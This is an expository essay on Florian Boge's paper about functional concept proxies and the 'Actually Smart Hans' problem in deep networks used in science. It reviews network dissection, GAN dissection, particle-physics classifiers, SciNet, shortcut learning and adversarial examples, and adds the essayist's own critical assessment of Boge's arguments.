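# Functional concept proxies and the Actually Smart Hans problem: Florian Boge on deep neural networks in science

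## What Boge asks and how the paper defines a functional concept proxy

A deep neural network is a mathematical function f_θ(x) with a very large number of adjustable parameters, together written θ. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or readings from a particle detector. The function has layers. In a common design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and replaces every negative result with zero. It then passes the result, h = max(0, Wx + b), to the next layer. The elements of the layers between input and output are called hidden units, and a hidden unit's activation is its value for a particular input. In training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with data, computes an error score (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

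This description amounts to fitting a curve to data, yet such networks have become important instruments in physics, biology and other sciences. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) asks what, if anything, is special about them as scientific instruments. The philosophy journal *Synthese* received the paper in November 2021, accepted it two years later and included it in its 2024 volume. Boge's answer is that networks develop internal stand-ins for concepts during training, without anyone putting them there. Boge calls these stand-ins functional concept proxies. Some of them might stand in for features of which no human has a concept. Scientists could then predict more than they understand, which Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans problem".

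Florian Boge is a philosopher of science at TU Dortmund University and the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, he sums up an earlier paper on the opacity of neural networks, which this one builds on. Scientists may not know in detail how a complicated computer simulation arrives at its output, and with a trained network they may also not know what it has found in the data.

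### AlphaFold2 and data-driven statistics

The paper opens with AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and biologists had tried for decades to work out its folded shape from its sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold2 competed with about 100 other methods in CASP14, a round of the field's regular prediction contest. Its predictions matched the measured structures to within measurement accuracy in two thirds of the test cases and came close in the rest. Boge later noted that experiments have established roughly 300,000 protein structures, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. Boge still considers it an open question why a protein folds as it does.

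Specialists who read the full description of AlphaFold2's method found little that was fundamentally new, and Boge goes through the parts to show why. AlphaFold2 arranges protein sequences into matrices that reveal their evolutionary connections, which is ordinary data preparation. Its core is a Transformer, a 2017 architecture from language processing that weights each item in a sequence by the items around it. A second network then builds the protein's structure under physical and geometrical constraints. Statisticians have long called such built-in preferences inductive bias.

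Boge accepts that networks are complex, generic data models that an algorithm optimises, but he argues that being a familiar type of model does not rule out unusual abilities. To a biochemist, a human body is only a very complex arrangement of molecules, yet it can do things that simpler arrangements cannot.

Later in the paper, Boge compares machine learning with statistics more closely. In some statistical work, a researcher derives from a theory how the data should be distributed, then checks whether they are. Other work aims only at prediction. For example, a shop that wants to know whether a customer will buy an item next week can fit a simple model to past purchases without any theory of shopping. Boge places machine learning close to this data-driven kind of statistics, or within it. AlphaFold2 returns a three-dimensional shape where a traditional model would return a probability distribution,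 and engineers often adopt techniques that lack a formal justification, but Boge calls neither difference fundamental. In Boge's view, the core difference is that networks develop concept proxies of their own, so the argument depends on what a proxy is, which in turn depends on what a concept is.

### What counts as a concept

Boge chooses a modest account of concepts, under which many animals have them, because he thinks a demanding enough account, such as one that requires language, would settle by fiat that no network has any.

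Half of it comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) imagines a dog that treats another dog, M, sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog, N, as a threat. A natural explanation is that the dog has distinct representations of M, N, *hunting partner* and *threat*, and can combine them in different ways. Camp calls this systematicity. She also requires stimulus-independence, meaning that the animal can represent what is not in front of it, as many animals do when they reach a distant place by a new route.

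The other half comes from Newen and Bartels (2007), *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, which builds on Irene Pepperberg's experiments with a grey parrot named Alex. When Pepperberg showed Alex a green, round object, the correct answer was *green* if she asked "What color?" and *round* if she asked "What shape?", although Alex saw the same thing both times. A later discussion of the case, *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, explains that Alex had to represent green as a colour, which takes more than responding in the same way to all green things. Pepperberg also tested Alex on unfamiliar objects, asking in what respect two of them were the same or different.

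Newen and Bartels conclude that a creature cannot have just one concept and needs a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept *red*, it also needs a contrasting colour, such as green, and at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as round and square. An object can be red and round or red and square, but not red and green. Newen and Bartels would ascribe such a net to a creature when that is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour.

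Boge combines the two accounts. In this modest sense, a concept is a fairly stable representation with at least minimal meaning. Its owner can revise it and combine it with others, and it explains what the owner manages to do. Stability matters because comparing M with N only makes sense if the dog applies the same notion of threat to both.

Quilty-Dunn disputes even this much, arguing that concepts need not be stimulus-independent and that they are representations of a certain sort, which a creature can have without any particular mental ability. This would be a problem for Boge, who distinguishes a proxy from a concept by what its owner can and cannot do in further tasks. If having a concept requires no particular ability, failing a further task does not show that the concept is missing.

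A scientific model is a representation, whereas a dog has a representation of M without being one itself. In the equation for a damped pendulum, for example, one symbol stands for friction because physicists use it that way. Boge denies that a network's weights represent anything in this way, since researchers do not use them to stand for parts of the system under study. At most, the function as a whole represents something about that system.

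Philosophers still disagree about whether deep neural networks represent their targets. Emily Sullivan has compared networks to highly idealised toy models, which represent their targets despite looking little like them. Kieval replies, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, that generic networks don't represent their targets because scientists have no shared conventions for mapping the networks' parts onto the world, though an architecture chosen on theoretical grounds can make up for that. Boge doesn't need to settle this dispute, because having concepts requires having representations, and a network might have representations whether or not it is one itself. Kieval even remarks that the network, not the human inquirer, uses the representations that form in training.

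### From proxy to functional concept proxy

Boge builds the definition in steps, starting with the ordinary meaning of "proxy" as something that replaces another thing only for certain purposes. For example, a colleague who votes for you on a committee does not take over the rest of your job, and a proxy variable in statistics correlates with the quantity of interest without matching it in every respect. So x is a proxy for y, relative to a set of contexts C, if and only if x plays the same roles as y in every context in C and fails to do so in at least one context outside C.

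These roles could be legal, as with the committee, or inferential, as with the statistical variable. Boge takes the roles of concepts to be causal. For example, my concept of a dog contributes to my saying "look at that dog" when one walks past, and to my expecting that shouting "sit" may have some effect. A proxy that plays the same causal roles as y throughout C is a functional proxy for y.

In the last step, cognitive tasks take the place of contexts. They include sorting things into known classes, finding new classes, and inferring from past cases to future ones. Let T be a set of such tasks. Then x is a functional concept proxy relative to T if and only if two conditions hold:

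- in every task in T, x has the causal roles that a concept would have, where a concept is the stable, revisable mental representation that one posits to explain its owner's abilities and successes;
- in at least one task t′ outside T, x does not have those roles.

The definition doesn't restrict what x is made of. It could be one hidden unit or a pattern of values spread over several layers. Boge suggests that the notion might also apply to plants, since it is harder to argue that plants have actual concepts than that insects do.

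For example, a network might sort ordinary photographs by whether they show a dog, with this sorting as the only task in T. If a certain pattern of activations appears when a photograph shows a dog, and causes the network to answer "dog", the first condition holds, because the concept *dog* has the same place in the causal chain when a person does the sorting. The second condition also holds if the pattern contributes nothing to a different task, such as predicting what the animal in the photograph will do when someone tells it to sit. A person would use the same concept for both tasks, because it is linked to training, commands and obedience, but the activation pattern has no such links. The pattern is therefore a functional concept proxy for *dog* relative to T.

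The example also shows how easily a system can meet the second condition. A classifier whose only outputs are "dog" and "not dog" cannot express any prediction about sitting, so its failure is little evidence of what happens inside it. Boge recommends a more demanding test: altering the task slightly, so that the network can still respond, and seeing whether its mistakes reveal missing links or links to things without meaning. The choice of t′ is also dated, because models that handle images and text together now routinely answer questions about dogs and commands. For such a model, one would have to look for the failure in a different task. Boge anticipated something like this, writing that systems with several kinds of input could make it much more defensible to speak of concepts outright.

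The definition also allows for a network that succeeds at tasks that people currently can't do. Boge considers a larger set of tasks, T*, which contains T plus some tasks in which the network succeeds by using its proxies but no human succeeds with the concepts now available. Suppose the dog-sorting network could look at photographs of healthy dogs and pick out those that will fall ill within five years, though no vet could say what distinguishes them. That task would belong to T* but not to T. Tasks at which the network fails lie outside T*.

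The picture is of two overlapping regions, one for what the network can do and one for what people can do, with T as the overlap. (Boge's footnote writes the overlap as T′ ∩ T, where T′ is the set of tasks on which the network fails. Read literally, that set is empty, since the network's proxies work in all of T. The picture comes out right if T′ is everything that human concepts can manage.)

### Which systems have proxies

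A referee for the journal asked what such a broad definition excludes. Does a linear regression model with a term for socio-economic status have a proxy for socio-economic status? Does an automatic door with an electric eye have one for *person*? Boge answers "presumably yes" to both, and adds that in both cases people put the proxy there. A door trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) might conceivably develop proxies its makers never planned, but one would need evidence for that.

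The referee also asked about a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained to tell dogs from other things. Boge treats it as a shallow neural network and allows that it might develop proxies, even for ears and tails that nobody had labelled. But he knows of no positive evidence for this of the sort that exists for deep networks. He thinks it is enough that the system's performance gives us reason to posit a proxy, even if no part inside the system is readable. We ascribe concepts to animals in the same way.

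Boge thinks deep networks stand out because they can develop proxies themselves, not merely because they have them. Boge offers no proof that all deep networks do this, and grants that other learning systems of similar complexity may do so too. Boge contrasts deep networks with something like the Rydberg formula, 1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/m²), which gives the wavelengths λ of hydrogen's spectral lines from pairs of whole numbers n and m and one adjustable constant R. The formula later helped Niels Bohr towards a model of the atom, but Bohr developed the new concepts, and it would be nonsense to credit the formula with them. Fitting the formula by computer would not change this, since a program that fits a bell curve to data does not develop proxies either. Boge attributes the difference to the adaptability of networks, which with enough units can approximate a very wide range of input–output relations,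 and to their partial autonomy in training, where the loss can resemble an agent's aim.

The comparison with older, symbolic AI is harder, because some of its programs did seem to learn concepts. The referee's example was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that moved blocks with a simulated robot arm and conversed about them. SHRDLU could work out what "it" referred to in a sentence and, when asked whether a block can support a pyramid, could search for an actual example. Boge concedes that SHRDLU may have had proxies for *block* and *pyramid* but doubts that it developed any from scratch.

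Boge's own candidate, a program by Patrick Winston, is stronger. It received positive and negative examples of a structure such as an arch and constructed a formal description of the class, without being given one beforehand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that Winston had given it nearly everything else, in a ready list of relations such as "left-of", "above" and "supported by". Boge draws two replies from this objection. The concept of an arch may already have been implicit in the list, so that the program only made explicit what its designer had supplied. Even if the program did develop a proxy, it could never have developed one for anything outside its list, so deep networks still differ from it enormously in extent.

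I think the first part of the reply rules out too much, because people supply ingredients to deep networks as well. They choose the architecture, they often provide the labels, such as which photographs show dogs, and they built physics and geometry into AlphaFold2. If supplying the ingredients means supplying the concept, many networks fail the test along with Winston's program. The second part still holds, because pixels are a far less specific starting point than a list of spatial relations, and far more can come out of them. But that is a difference of degree, as Boge partly concedes when he suggests that one might have to describe the novelty as one of "unprecedented extent".

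### How much the definition leaves open

Boge calls the definition "deliberately permissive", and the cases above show that it is. It also seems permissive in a more awkward way that those cases don't illustrate, because nothing in it fixes T in advance. One can wait to see where a network succeeds, then include those tasks in T and exclude the failures. Both conditions then hold almost automatically for any system with limited abilities, and calling something a proxy relative to T only records past results, without helping to predict how the network will handle the next photograph. The remedy is to specify T first, by a description such as "photographs of dogs taken in daylight with an ordinary camera", and then test the network on new cases that fit. Boge does not impose this requirement, but proxies can explain success only if it is met.

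The definition is also hard to apply to the worry that motivates the paper, which is about features for which nobody has a concept. Under the definition, a proxy x has the causal roles that a concept y would have, so when nobody has the concept, it is unclear what y would be. T* does not settle this. It covers a familiar proxy, say for *dog*, that turns out to be useful in tasks beyond human reach, but it does not obviously cover an activation pattern with no human counterpart in any task.

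Boge's nearest reply is in a footnote, where he writes that proxies are "simply different from concepts", not necessarily derived from them and not generally inferior. This rules out reading "proxy" as a poor copy, but it does not identify the concept y that the proxy is supposed to match. A better answer comes from a later passage, in which Boge imagines a network developing a proxy that only a new and exotic concept could match. On that reading, y may be a merely possible concept, one that some future physicist might form, and the definition does extend to the worrying cases, though nobody can check the match. We can compare what an activation pattern does with what the concept *dog* does in us, but when no one has yet formed the concept, we can observe only that the network succeeds and that something inside it contributes to the success.

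## The experiments behind the proxies, and why Boge does not call them concepts

For familiar concepts such as *tree* or *mass*, researchers can go beyond observing that a network succeeds by comparing its hidden units with what people see in the same data and by switching units off. Boge draws mainly on five experiments published between 2014 and 2020, two on images and three on physics. None was testing Boge's definition, so each result needs checking against it.

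### Matching hidden units to labelled images

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Each hidden unit in such a network produces a map of where in the image it responds. The researchers compared these maps with regions that people had labelled, often pixel by pixel, in a large collection of images. The labels covered nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

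For each unit, the team chose a cut-off that its activation exceeds in only 0.5% of locations, and marked the places above it. They then compared the marked region M with the region L that carries a given label:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This "intersection over union" divides the total area the two regions share across the images by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. The team counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

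Units in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while later layers had more detectors for objects and their parts. Many of these objects were not among the network's output categories. One network trained only to distinguish types of places had a unit for table lamps. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions another example, *airplane*, which emerged in a network that had to recognise airfields and hangars. This is the sort of thing Boge means by a proxy that nobody built into the network.

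Bau and colleagues tested whether any mixture of units would match some label by replacing the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserve all the information, so a suitably adjusted next layer can classify images exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so good performance does not guarantee that units match concepts.

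### Removing trees from generated images

A unit that responds to trees might still contribute nothing to what the network does with them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *GAN Dissection* on generative adversarial networks. One part of such a network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and another part is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs.

The later layers of a generator compute the image from the activations of an earlier layer and nothing else. Those activations must therefore contain the information that a tree will appear. The team asked whether a small, separable set of units carries it. They searched for the set with the largest average causal effect:

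δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on is the image when they force the units to a fixed high value, x_off is the image when they set the units to zero (called ablation), and s is how much of the image a separate network labels as tree.

As Bau and colleagues ablated more "tree" units in a generator of church scenes, the trees disappeared and the buildings remained. In conference rooms, ablating 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The team suggests that the generator had no alternative to chairs, because every conference room in its training data has them.

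Boge compares ablation to Alzheimer's disease. Patients who cannot name a particular item often also fail to sort it, define it or match it to a picture, which suggests they have lost the concept. The comparison supports the idea that concepts have causal roles, but the evidence from patients is failure across several tasks, and the generator has only one task. The chairs are also a problem, because Boge's definition requires a proxy to have all the causal roles of a concept within its set of tasks.

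### How good is the evidence for concept units?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two requirements for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies (coactivation), and removing or manipulating it must take away or change what the concept contributes to the prediction (functional role). Network dissection tests only coactivation, and Freiesleben finds even its evidence for coactivation weak. The network dissection paper does not justify its threshold of 0.04, and the best examples it shows reach only about 0.30. In one network, up to 37 units count as detectors for *airplane*.

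A score of 0.30 is a closer match than it may seem, because two regions of equal size get that score when they share 46% of their area. The cut-off also limits the score. If a unit can mark only one location in 200 and a concept fills one in 20, the unit will score only about 0.1 even if it never marks a wrong location. At a score of 0.04, however, two equal regions share less than 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues reply that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. This justifies comparing networks, but it isn't enough to call a particular unit a lamp detector.

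On functional role, Freiesleben cites ablation experiments in which removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

Results in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), make that inference look doubtful. When they removed one unit that responded to beds, accuracy over 365 types of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues chose those ten units for how much their removal lowered accuracy, not for their overlap with a labelled concept. The result therefore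 shows that small groups of units matter to a class, but not that such a group stands for any one thing.

Most of this criticism does not apply to Boge's definition, which allows a proxy to be a pattern spread over many units and layers. Freiesleben argues against the view that single units store human concepts, but accepts that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, which is more than Boge claims. Freiesleben also views GAN dissection more favorably, because it studies the effects of manipulating units.

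The criticism weakens Boge's evidence, since network dissection looks only at single units and only at coactivation. Boge cannot simply appeal to distributed patterns instead, because if a layer contains all the information needed to draw a tree, some pattern in it will correlate with trees however the network works. A distributed proxy is interesting only if researchers can identify it and show that changing it affects trees and little else, as GAN dissection did.

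Testing with concept activation vectors is one way to look for distributed patterns. A user collects images that show a concept and others that do not, and finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates the two groups. The user then checks whether moving along that direction changes the network's output. But Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction might stand for *orange* instead of *basketball*.

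Räz criticizes all such methods because a set of examples does not fix what a concept means. Where people see an aeroplane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Network dissection also chooses the best label from a fixed list, and the right one may not be on it. Bau and colleagues found a unit that consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of a picture. Their automatic method had no label for this pattern, though people could easily recognize it. But asking people would not help if no human had the concept. Räz still thinks these methods provide evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts, but recommends combining several of them and testing them on artificial data.

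### Particle physics and the link to success

Boge also claims that proxies are a major reason why networks succeed, and he draws on particle physics to support this. Detectors measure fairly basic quantities, such as the momentum of each particle that leaves a collision. Physicists use these to calculate higher-level features, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. In suitable units, m² = E² − |p|², where E and p are the total energy and momentum of the decay products.

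In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson (signal) from collisions that produced the same final particles by another route (background). Some networks received 21 basic features, some seven reconstructed masses, and some both. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random signal collision above a random background collision. Guessing gives 0.5.

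| Network | Basic features | Reconstructed masses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, one hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep, five layers | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The masses contain no new information, since physicists calculate them from the basic features. They help the shallow network because it fails to find these combinations of features itself. The deep network gains almost nothing from them, which suggests that it already computes something equally useful.

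But that something need not be the masses. The deep network does worse when given only the masses than when given the basic features, so it must also use information that the masses leave out. Boge concedes that this makes the connection between higher-level features and success less clear. In a second test, with supersymmetric particles, the deep network's advantage was much smaller. It scored 0.879 at best, while the shallow network scored 0.875.

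Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, offer a more direct test. They simulated collisions that produce an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. In the signal events the pair comes from a hypothetical heavy particle called Z′, and in the background events from a photon. The reconstructed mass of the pair clusters around the Z′ mass in the signal and falls off smoothly in the background. Their method, data planing, removes such a difference from the data:

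1. Choose a variable, such as the reconstructed mass. Sort the signal events into bins by its value, and do the same for the background events.
2. Weight each event by the inverse of the number of events in its bin. If one bin holds 900 events and another holds 100, their events count for 1/900 and 1/100 each, so both bins have a total weight of 1.
3. The variable now has the same flat distribution in signal and background, so it no longer helps to tell them apart.
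4. Train a new network on the weighted events. The drop in AUC shows how much the variable contributed.
5. If the new network still does better than guessing, plane a second variable together with the first and repeat.

Planing the mass lowered the deep network's AUC from 0.989 to 0.494 when the Z′ interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles. When the Z′ interacted only with left-handed particles, some information remained, and even a network without hidden layers reached 0.627. Chang and colleagues then also planed the rapidity difference, which compares how closely the electron and the positron follow the beam. This lowered the deep network's AUC to 0.532, and they leave open whether the small remainder is physics or noise from the binning.

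Boge describes the procedure as robbing the network of information "after training", but the team trained new networks on the planed data. The original network's success must still have depended on differences in mass, because without them no network could separate the events. But planing changes the data and doesn't locate anything inside a network. The Z′ had a single mass in these simulations, so a network only had to register how close an event's mass was to that value, and it might have done so only in its final output. In a simpler example from Chang and colleagues, a network can learn a round boundary between two groups of points but has "no mechanism of discovering it is a circle".

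Boge fills this gap by assuming that someone who looked for units that track the mass could have found them, and that ablating those units would probably have caused the same losses as planing. This is plausible, but nobody ran the experiment on this network.

### SciNet and the pendulum

The evidence that such units can exist comes from SciNet, a network that Iten, Metger and colleagues built to imitate how physicists model a system (*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, 2018). Its first half, the encoder, compresses observations into a few numbers, the activations of the "latent" units. Its second half, the decoder, receives only these numbers and a question, which it has to answer.

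In one test, SciNet received simulated positions of a damped pendulum and had to predict its position at a later time. Iten and colleagues report that SciNet stored the frequency and the damping factor in separate latent units and set unnecessary units to zero. Boge describes one of three latent units as tracking the damping constant b, another as tracking the spring constant k, and the third as barely active. The two descriptions are closely related because, for a mass m, the frequency ω is given by ω² = k/m − b²/4m².

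For Boge's purposes, this is the best of the physics cases. The decoder gets all its information about the particular pendulum from the latent units, so these units clearly have a causal role, and researchers know where they are. The network of Chang and colleagues has no such bottleneck, so we can't infer that it has similar units.

SciNet's designers also trained it under constraints that favoured physicists' own variables. It had to use few latent units and make them statistically independent. In another test, they gave SciNet the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and it stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. SciNet developed these proxies without being given the angles, but the designers had allowed the stored numbers to change only by a constant amount at each time step. Angles seen from the Sun fit that rule because the simulation used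 circular orbits.

### Why Boge does not call them concepts

Boge gives two reasons to be cautious about calling these units and patterns concepts, even if they do much of what concepts do.

One reason Boge does not call the proxies concepts is that he sees little evidence that present AI systems are conscious. Concepts are usually taken to be mental representations, and some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that nothing can be about anything unless consciousness is involved at some point. Boge adds that conscious experience sometimes helps explain what a concept lets people do. For example, someone might imagine a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides and infer that its angles always have the same sum.

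Boge recognises that this reason is weaker. Many philosophers accept tacit representations, which guide behaviour without entering consciousness, and the modest account of concepts that Boge adopts does not include consciousness. On that account, consciousness would matter only if some task required it.

Boge relies more on semantic plasticity, people's ability to enrich a concept by linking it to other representations that already have meaning. In an example he takes from Gadi Singer of Intel Labs, new biology students may know only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", but over time they connect it with prions, diabetes and antibiotics. A network's architecture limits the connections any part of it can form. Boge admits that brains are finite too, so he puts more weight on training, which usually minimises a single loss, whereas a person can practise arithmetic first and the guitar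 afterwards.

However, engineers can train a network on one task and reuse parts of it for another, often with little new data. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that networks learn general and reliable concepts. This reuse also weakens Boge's point about training, because a second round of training can connect existing features to new ones. Boge could still ask whether the new connections link meaningful representations or only further statistical patterns.

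In the physics cases, Boge considers it utterly implausible that the networks had the concept of mass, because they had no conception of particles that scatter and decay. He expects them to fail at any task that requires connecting mass to these processes.

### Beds and smudges

Boge's main evidence that the links are missing comes from GAN dissection. Bau and colleagues also looked for units that cause visible defects in the generated images, and found 20 out of 512. Boge describes typical defects as vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. When the team ablated the 20 units, the defects disappeared.

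A person would hardly learn to associate beds with greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that if the generator had a network of meanings, it would have to connect *bed* with a meaningless blob. He doesn't think that attributing such a network to the generator is the most fruitful way to explain what it does. He thinks it has only learned which pixel patterns go together. He suggests that smudges might even be common in photographs of beds, hidden under other patterns where people can't see them.

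The measurements in the GAN paper fit this suggestion badly. The team used a standard measure of the distance between generated images and real photographs, where a lower score is better. Ablating the 20 units reduced the score from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. If the smudges reproduced a hidden regularity in the photographs, removing them should have made the images less realistic, but it made them more realistic. The score relies on features that another network extracts, so it could miss a very faint pattern. The parts of the images without defects also stayed the same, so the beds did not depend on the smudge units. The smudges look more like flaws in execution than a sign that the network connected the concept *bed* with smudges.

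Another experiment in the same paper suggests more structure than Boge allows. The team set 20 "door" units to the same high value at different places in church scenes. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size, material and style that suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on trees, because later layers suppressed it. This resembles the minimal semantic net of Newen and Bartels, in which only some combinations are possible. The network could also have learned a mere correlation, since photographs rarely show doors in the sky. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing a combination that is sensible but absent from the training data.

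A defender of concepts could also reply that the generator has a concept people lack, *greyish-violet smudge*. Boge answers that this stretches the word "concept" too far. He argues that concepts get their identity from their meaning and their links to other meaningful representations, and that correlations between pixel patterns explain the smudges equally well.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the Actually Smart Hans problem, which depends on networks using features that are valuable even though they mean nothing to people yet. So the smudges cannot be ruled out just because they mean nothing to people. A better reason is that they make the generator worse at its own task, since human raters found the images more realistic without them 72.4% of the time. But that makes the smudges mistakes, and someone who has the concept of a bed can still make mistakes in drawing one. Boge's case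 for saying "proxy" then rests mainly on plasticity and on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed in ways that people barely notice but that cause a network to make errors.

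## Clever Hans and the Actually Smart Hans

Adversarial examples are part of a wider worry that a network can do well for the wrong reasons. This worry is usually named after Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reports that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found Hans was reacting to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of similar problems in machine learning, Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

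A network has a Clever Hans problem if it succeeds by relying on features that do not hold beyond its training and test data, or at least not in all the data that matter.

### Shortcuts in photographs, pinball and particle physics

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on nearly 10,000 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels of the input. For some pictures of horses, one classifier's score came mostly from a corner with a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag considerably lowered the score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

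The classifier that read the tag was a Fisher vector model, which is an older technique and not a deep network. The deep network in the same comparison responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But it had learned a different shortcut, which was to treat a plain blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. The network could only take square images, so the researchers had to fill in the borders of the others, and around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. They missed this shortcut when they inspected the relevance maps by hand, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

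Another deep network played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. It moved the ball over a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, then nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a switch, scoring indefinitely. It never used the flippers. On a physical machine, a few strong nudges would trigger the tilt mechanism and end the player's turn. Boge describes the network as having an erroneous proxy for *pinball*, as if it were mostly a nudging game. But nudging works in the Atari program, so the proxy is erroneous only if the set of tasks includes physical machines.

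The same dependence on the set of tasks appears in particle physics. Physicists have often discovered particles by looking for a narrow bump in an otherwise smooth distribution of reconstructed masses. To train a classifier for a hypothetical particle, they simulate the particle with an assumed mass. Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, point out that training then strongly pushes a neural network to "learn the mass". A network that has learned one assumed mass may miss a real particle with a different one. It may also select background events near the assumed mass, producing a bump where there is no particle. Kasieczka and Shih therefore train the classifier to keep its output independent of mass. Yet Chang and colleagues' network succeeded by using mass, which Boge treats as a useful proxy in that case.

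More recent work found shortcuts in models that learn without labels. Developers build many other systems on top of such models, so a flaw in one model can reappear in all the systems built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, call the effect "widespread". In one test, they took a model that had learned from a very large collection of X-rays and trained a classifier on top of it to recognise Covid-19. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The test images came from two sources. The classifier made no mistakes on those from the first, none of which showed Covid-19, but among the more varied images from the second, it reported Covid-19 in 40% of the cases without the disease. The underlying model had treated X-rays as similar because they carried similar written annotations.

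Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a method for spotting manufacturing defects. The share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26% when the team switched to a better way of resizing the images, which removed fine pixel-level detail the detector had relied on. This detector compares pixels directly, without a deep network, but a more sophisticated one that uses a deep network also got noticeably worse. "Widespread" here means that the effect appeared in most of the handful of models the team examined, and is not an estimate of how many models in use have the problem.

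### Adversarial examples as evidence against concepts

Researchers can also provoke such failures on purpose. In the best-known adversarial example, a network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with moderate confidence. When researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, GoogLeNet classified the picture as a gibbon with higher confidence.

The noise looks random, but it comes from a calculation:

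x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the list of pixel values, L is the loss for the correct answer, and ∇ₓL is the rate at which L changes with each value. Every value moves by the same tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes that nobody can see may together have a large effect on the output.

Engineers can add such images to the training data, with the correct labels, and the network will learn to handle them. Boge is more interested in the weaknesses that remain. The network is still vulnerable to "unforeseen attacks", which use a different method from the one it was trained on. Simulated snow or fog can cause serious errors, and heavier snow does not always cause more of them, although it hides more of the object from people.

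Networks also have "blind spots", images that people recognise easily and the network classifies correctly, but that are far from all the training data. Researchers measure this distance by comparing an image's activations in a hidden layer with those of the most similar training images. Slightly shifting and rescaling the pixel values of these images is enough to produce adversarial examples, even if the network was previously trained against attacks.

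Boge compares this to a fugitive who gets past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, because the officer has only seen him in photographs. Boge thinks it would be contrived to attribute the mistake to alien concepts, and that we would sooner suspect sudden dementia. He makes the same point with Alex the parrot. Suppose Alex had only seen perfect circles but called a yellow ellipse round, then stopped doing so after someone stretched it slightly and darkened its colour. Boge would conclude that Alex had only learned to group certain combinations of stimuli, which is not enough for a concept of roundness. Similarly, if a network has only learned which pixel patterns usually accompany an object, a small change can disrupt those patterns without affecting what people see.

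The comparison with the officer assumes that the change is small for the one being fooled. A little make-up is a small change for any police officer, but the panda noise is small only to human eyes. The attacker calculated it to affect the network as much as possible. A fairer comparison would be a disguise designed by someone who knew exactly which details the officer checks. Such a disguise could fool an officer with perfectly good concepts.

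There is also evidence that some of these mistakes are less alien than they look. When the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess which labels a machine would choose, people did much better than chance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the usual comparison is unfair to networks, which have to pick one label from a short list and cannot indicate that a picture only looks a bit like a gibbon. Boge replies that these experiments cover only selected adversarial examples, those that still partly match human perception. His reply seems right for the panda, since the noise does not look like a gibbon to anyone.

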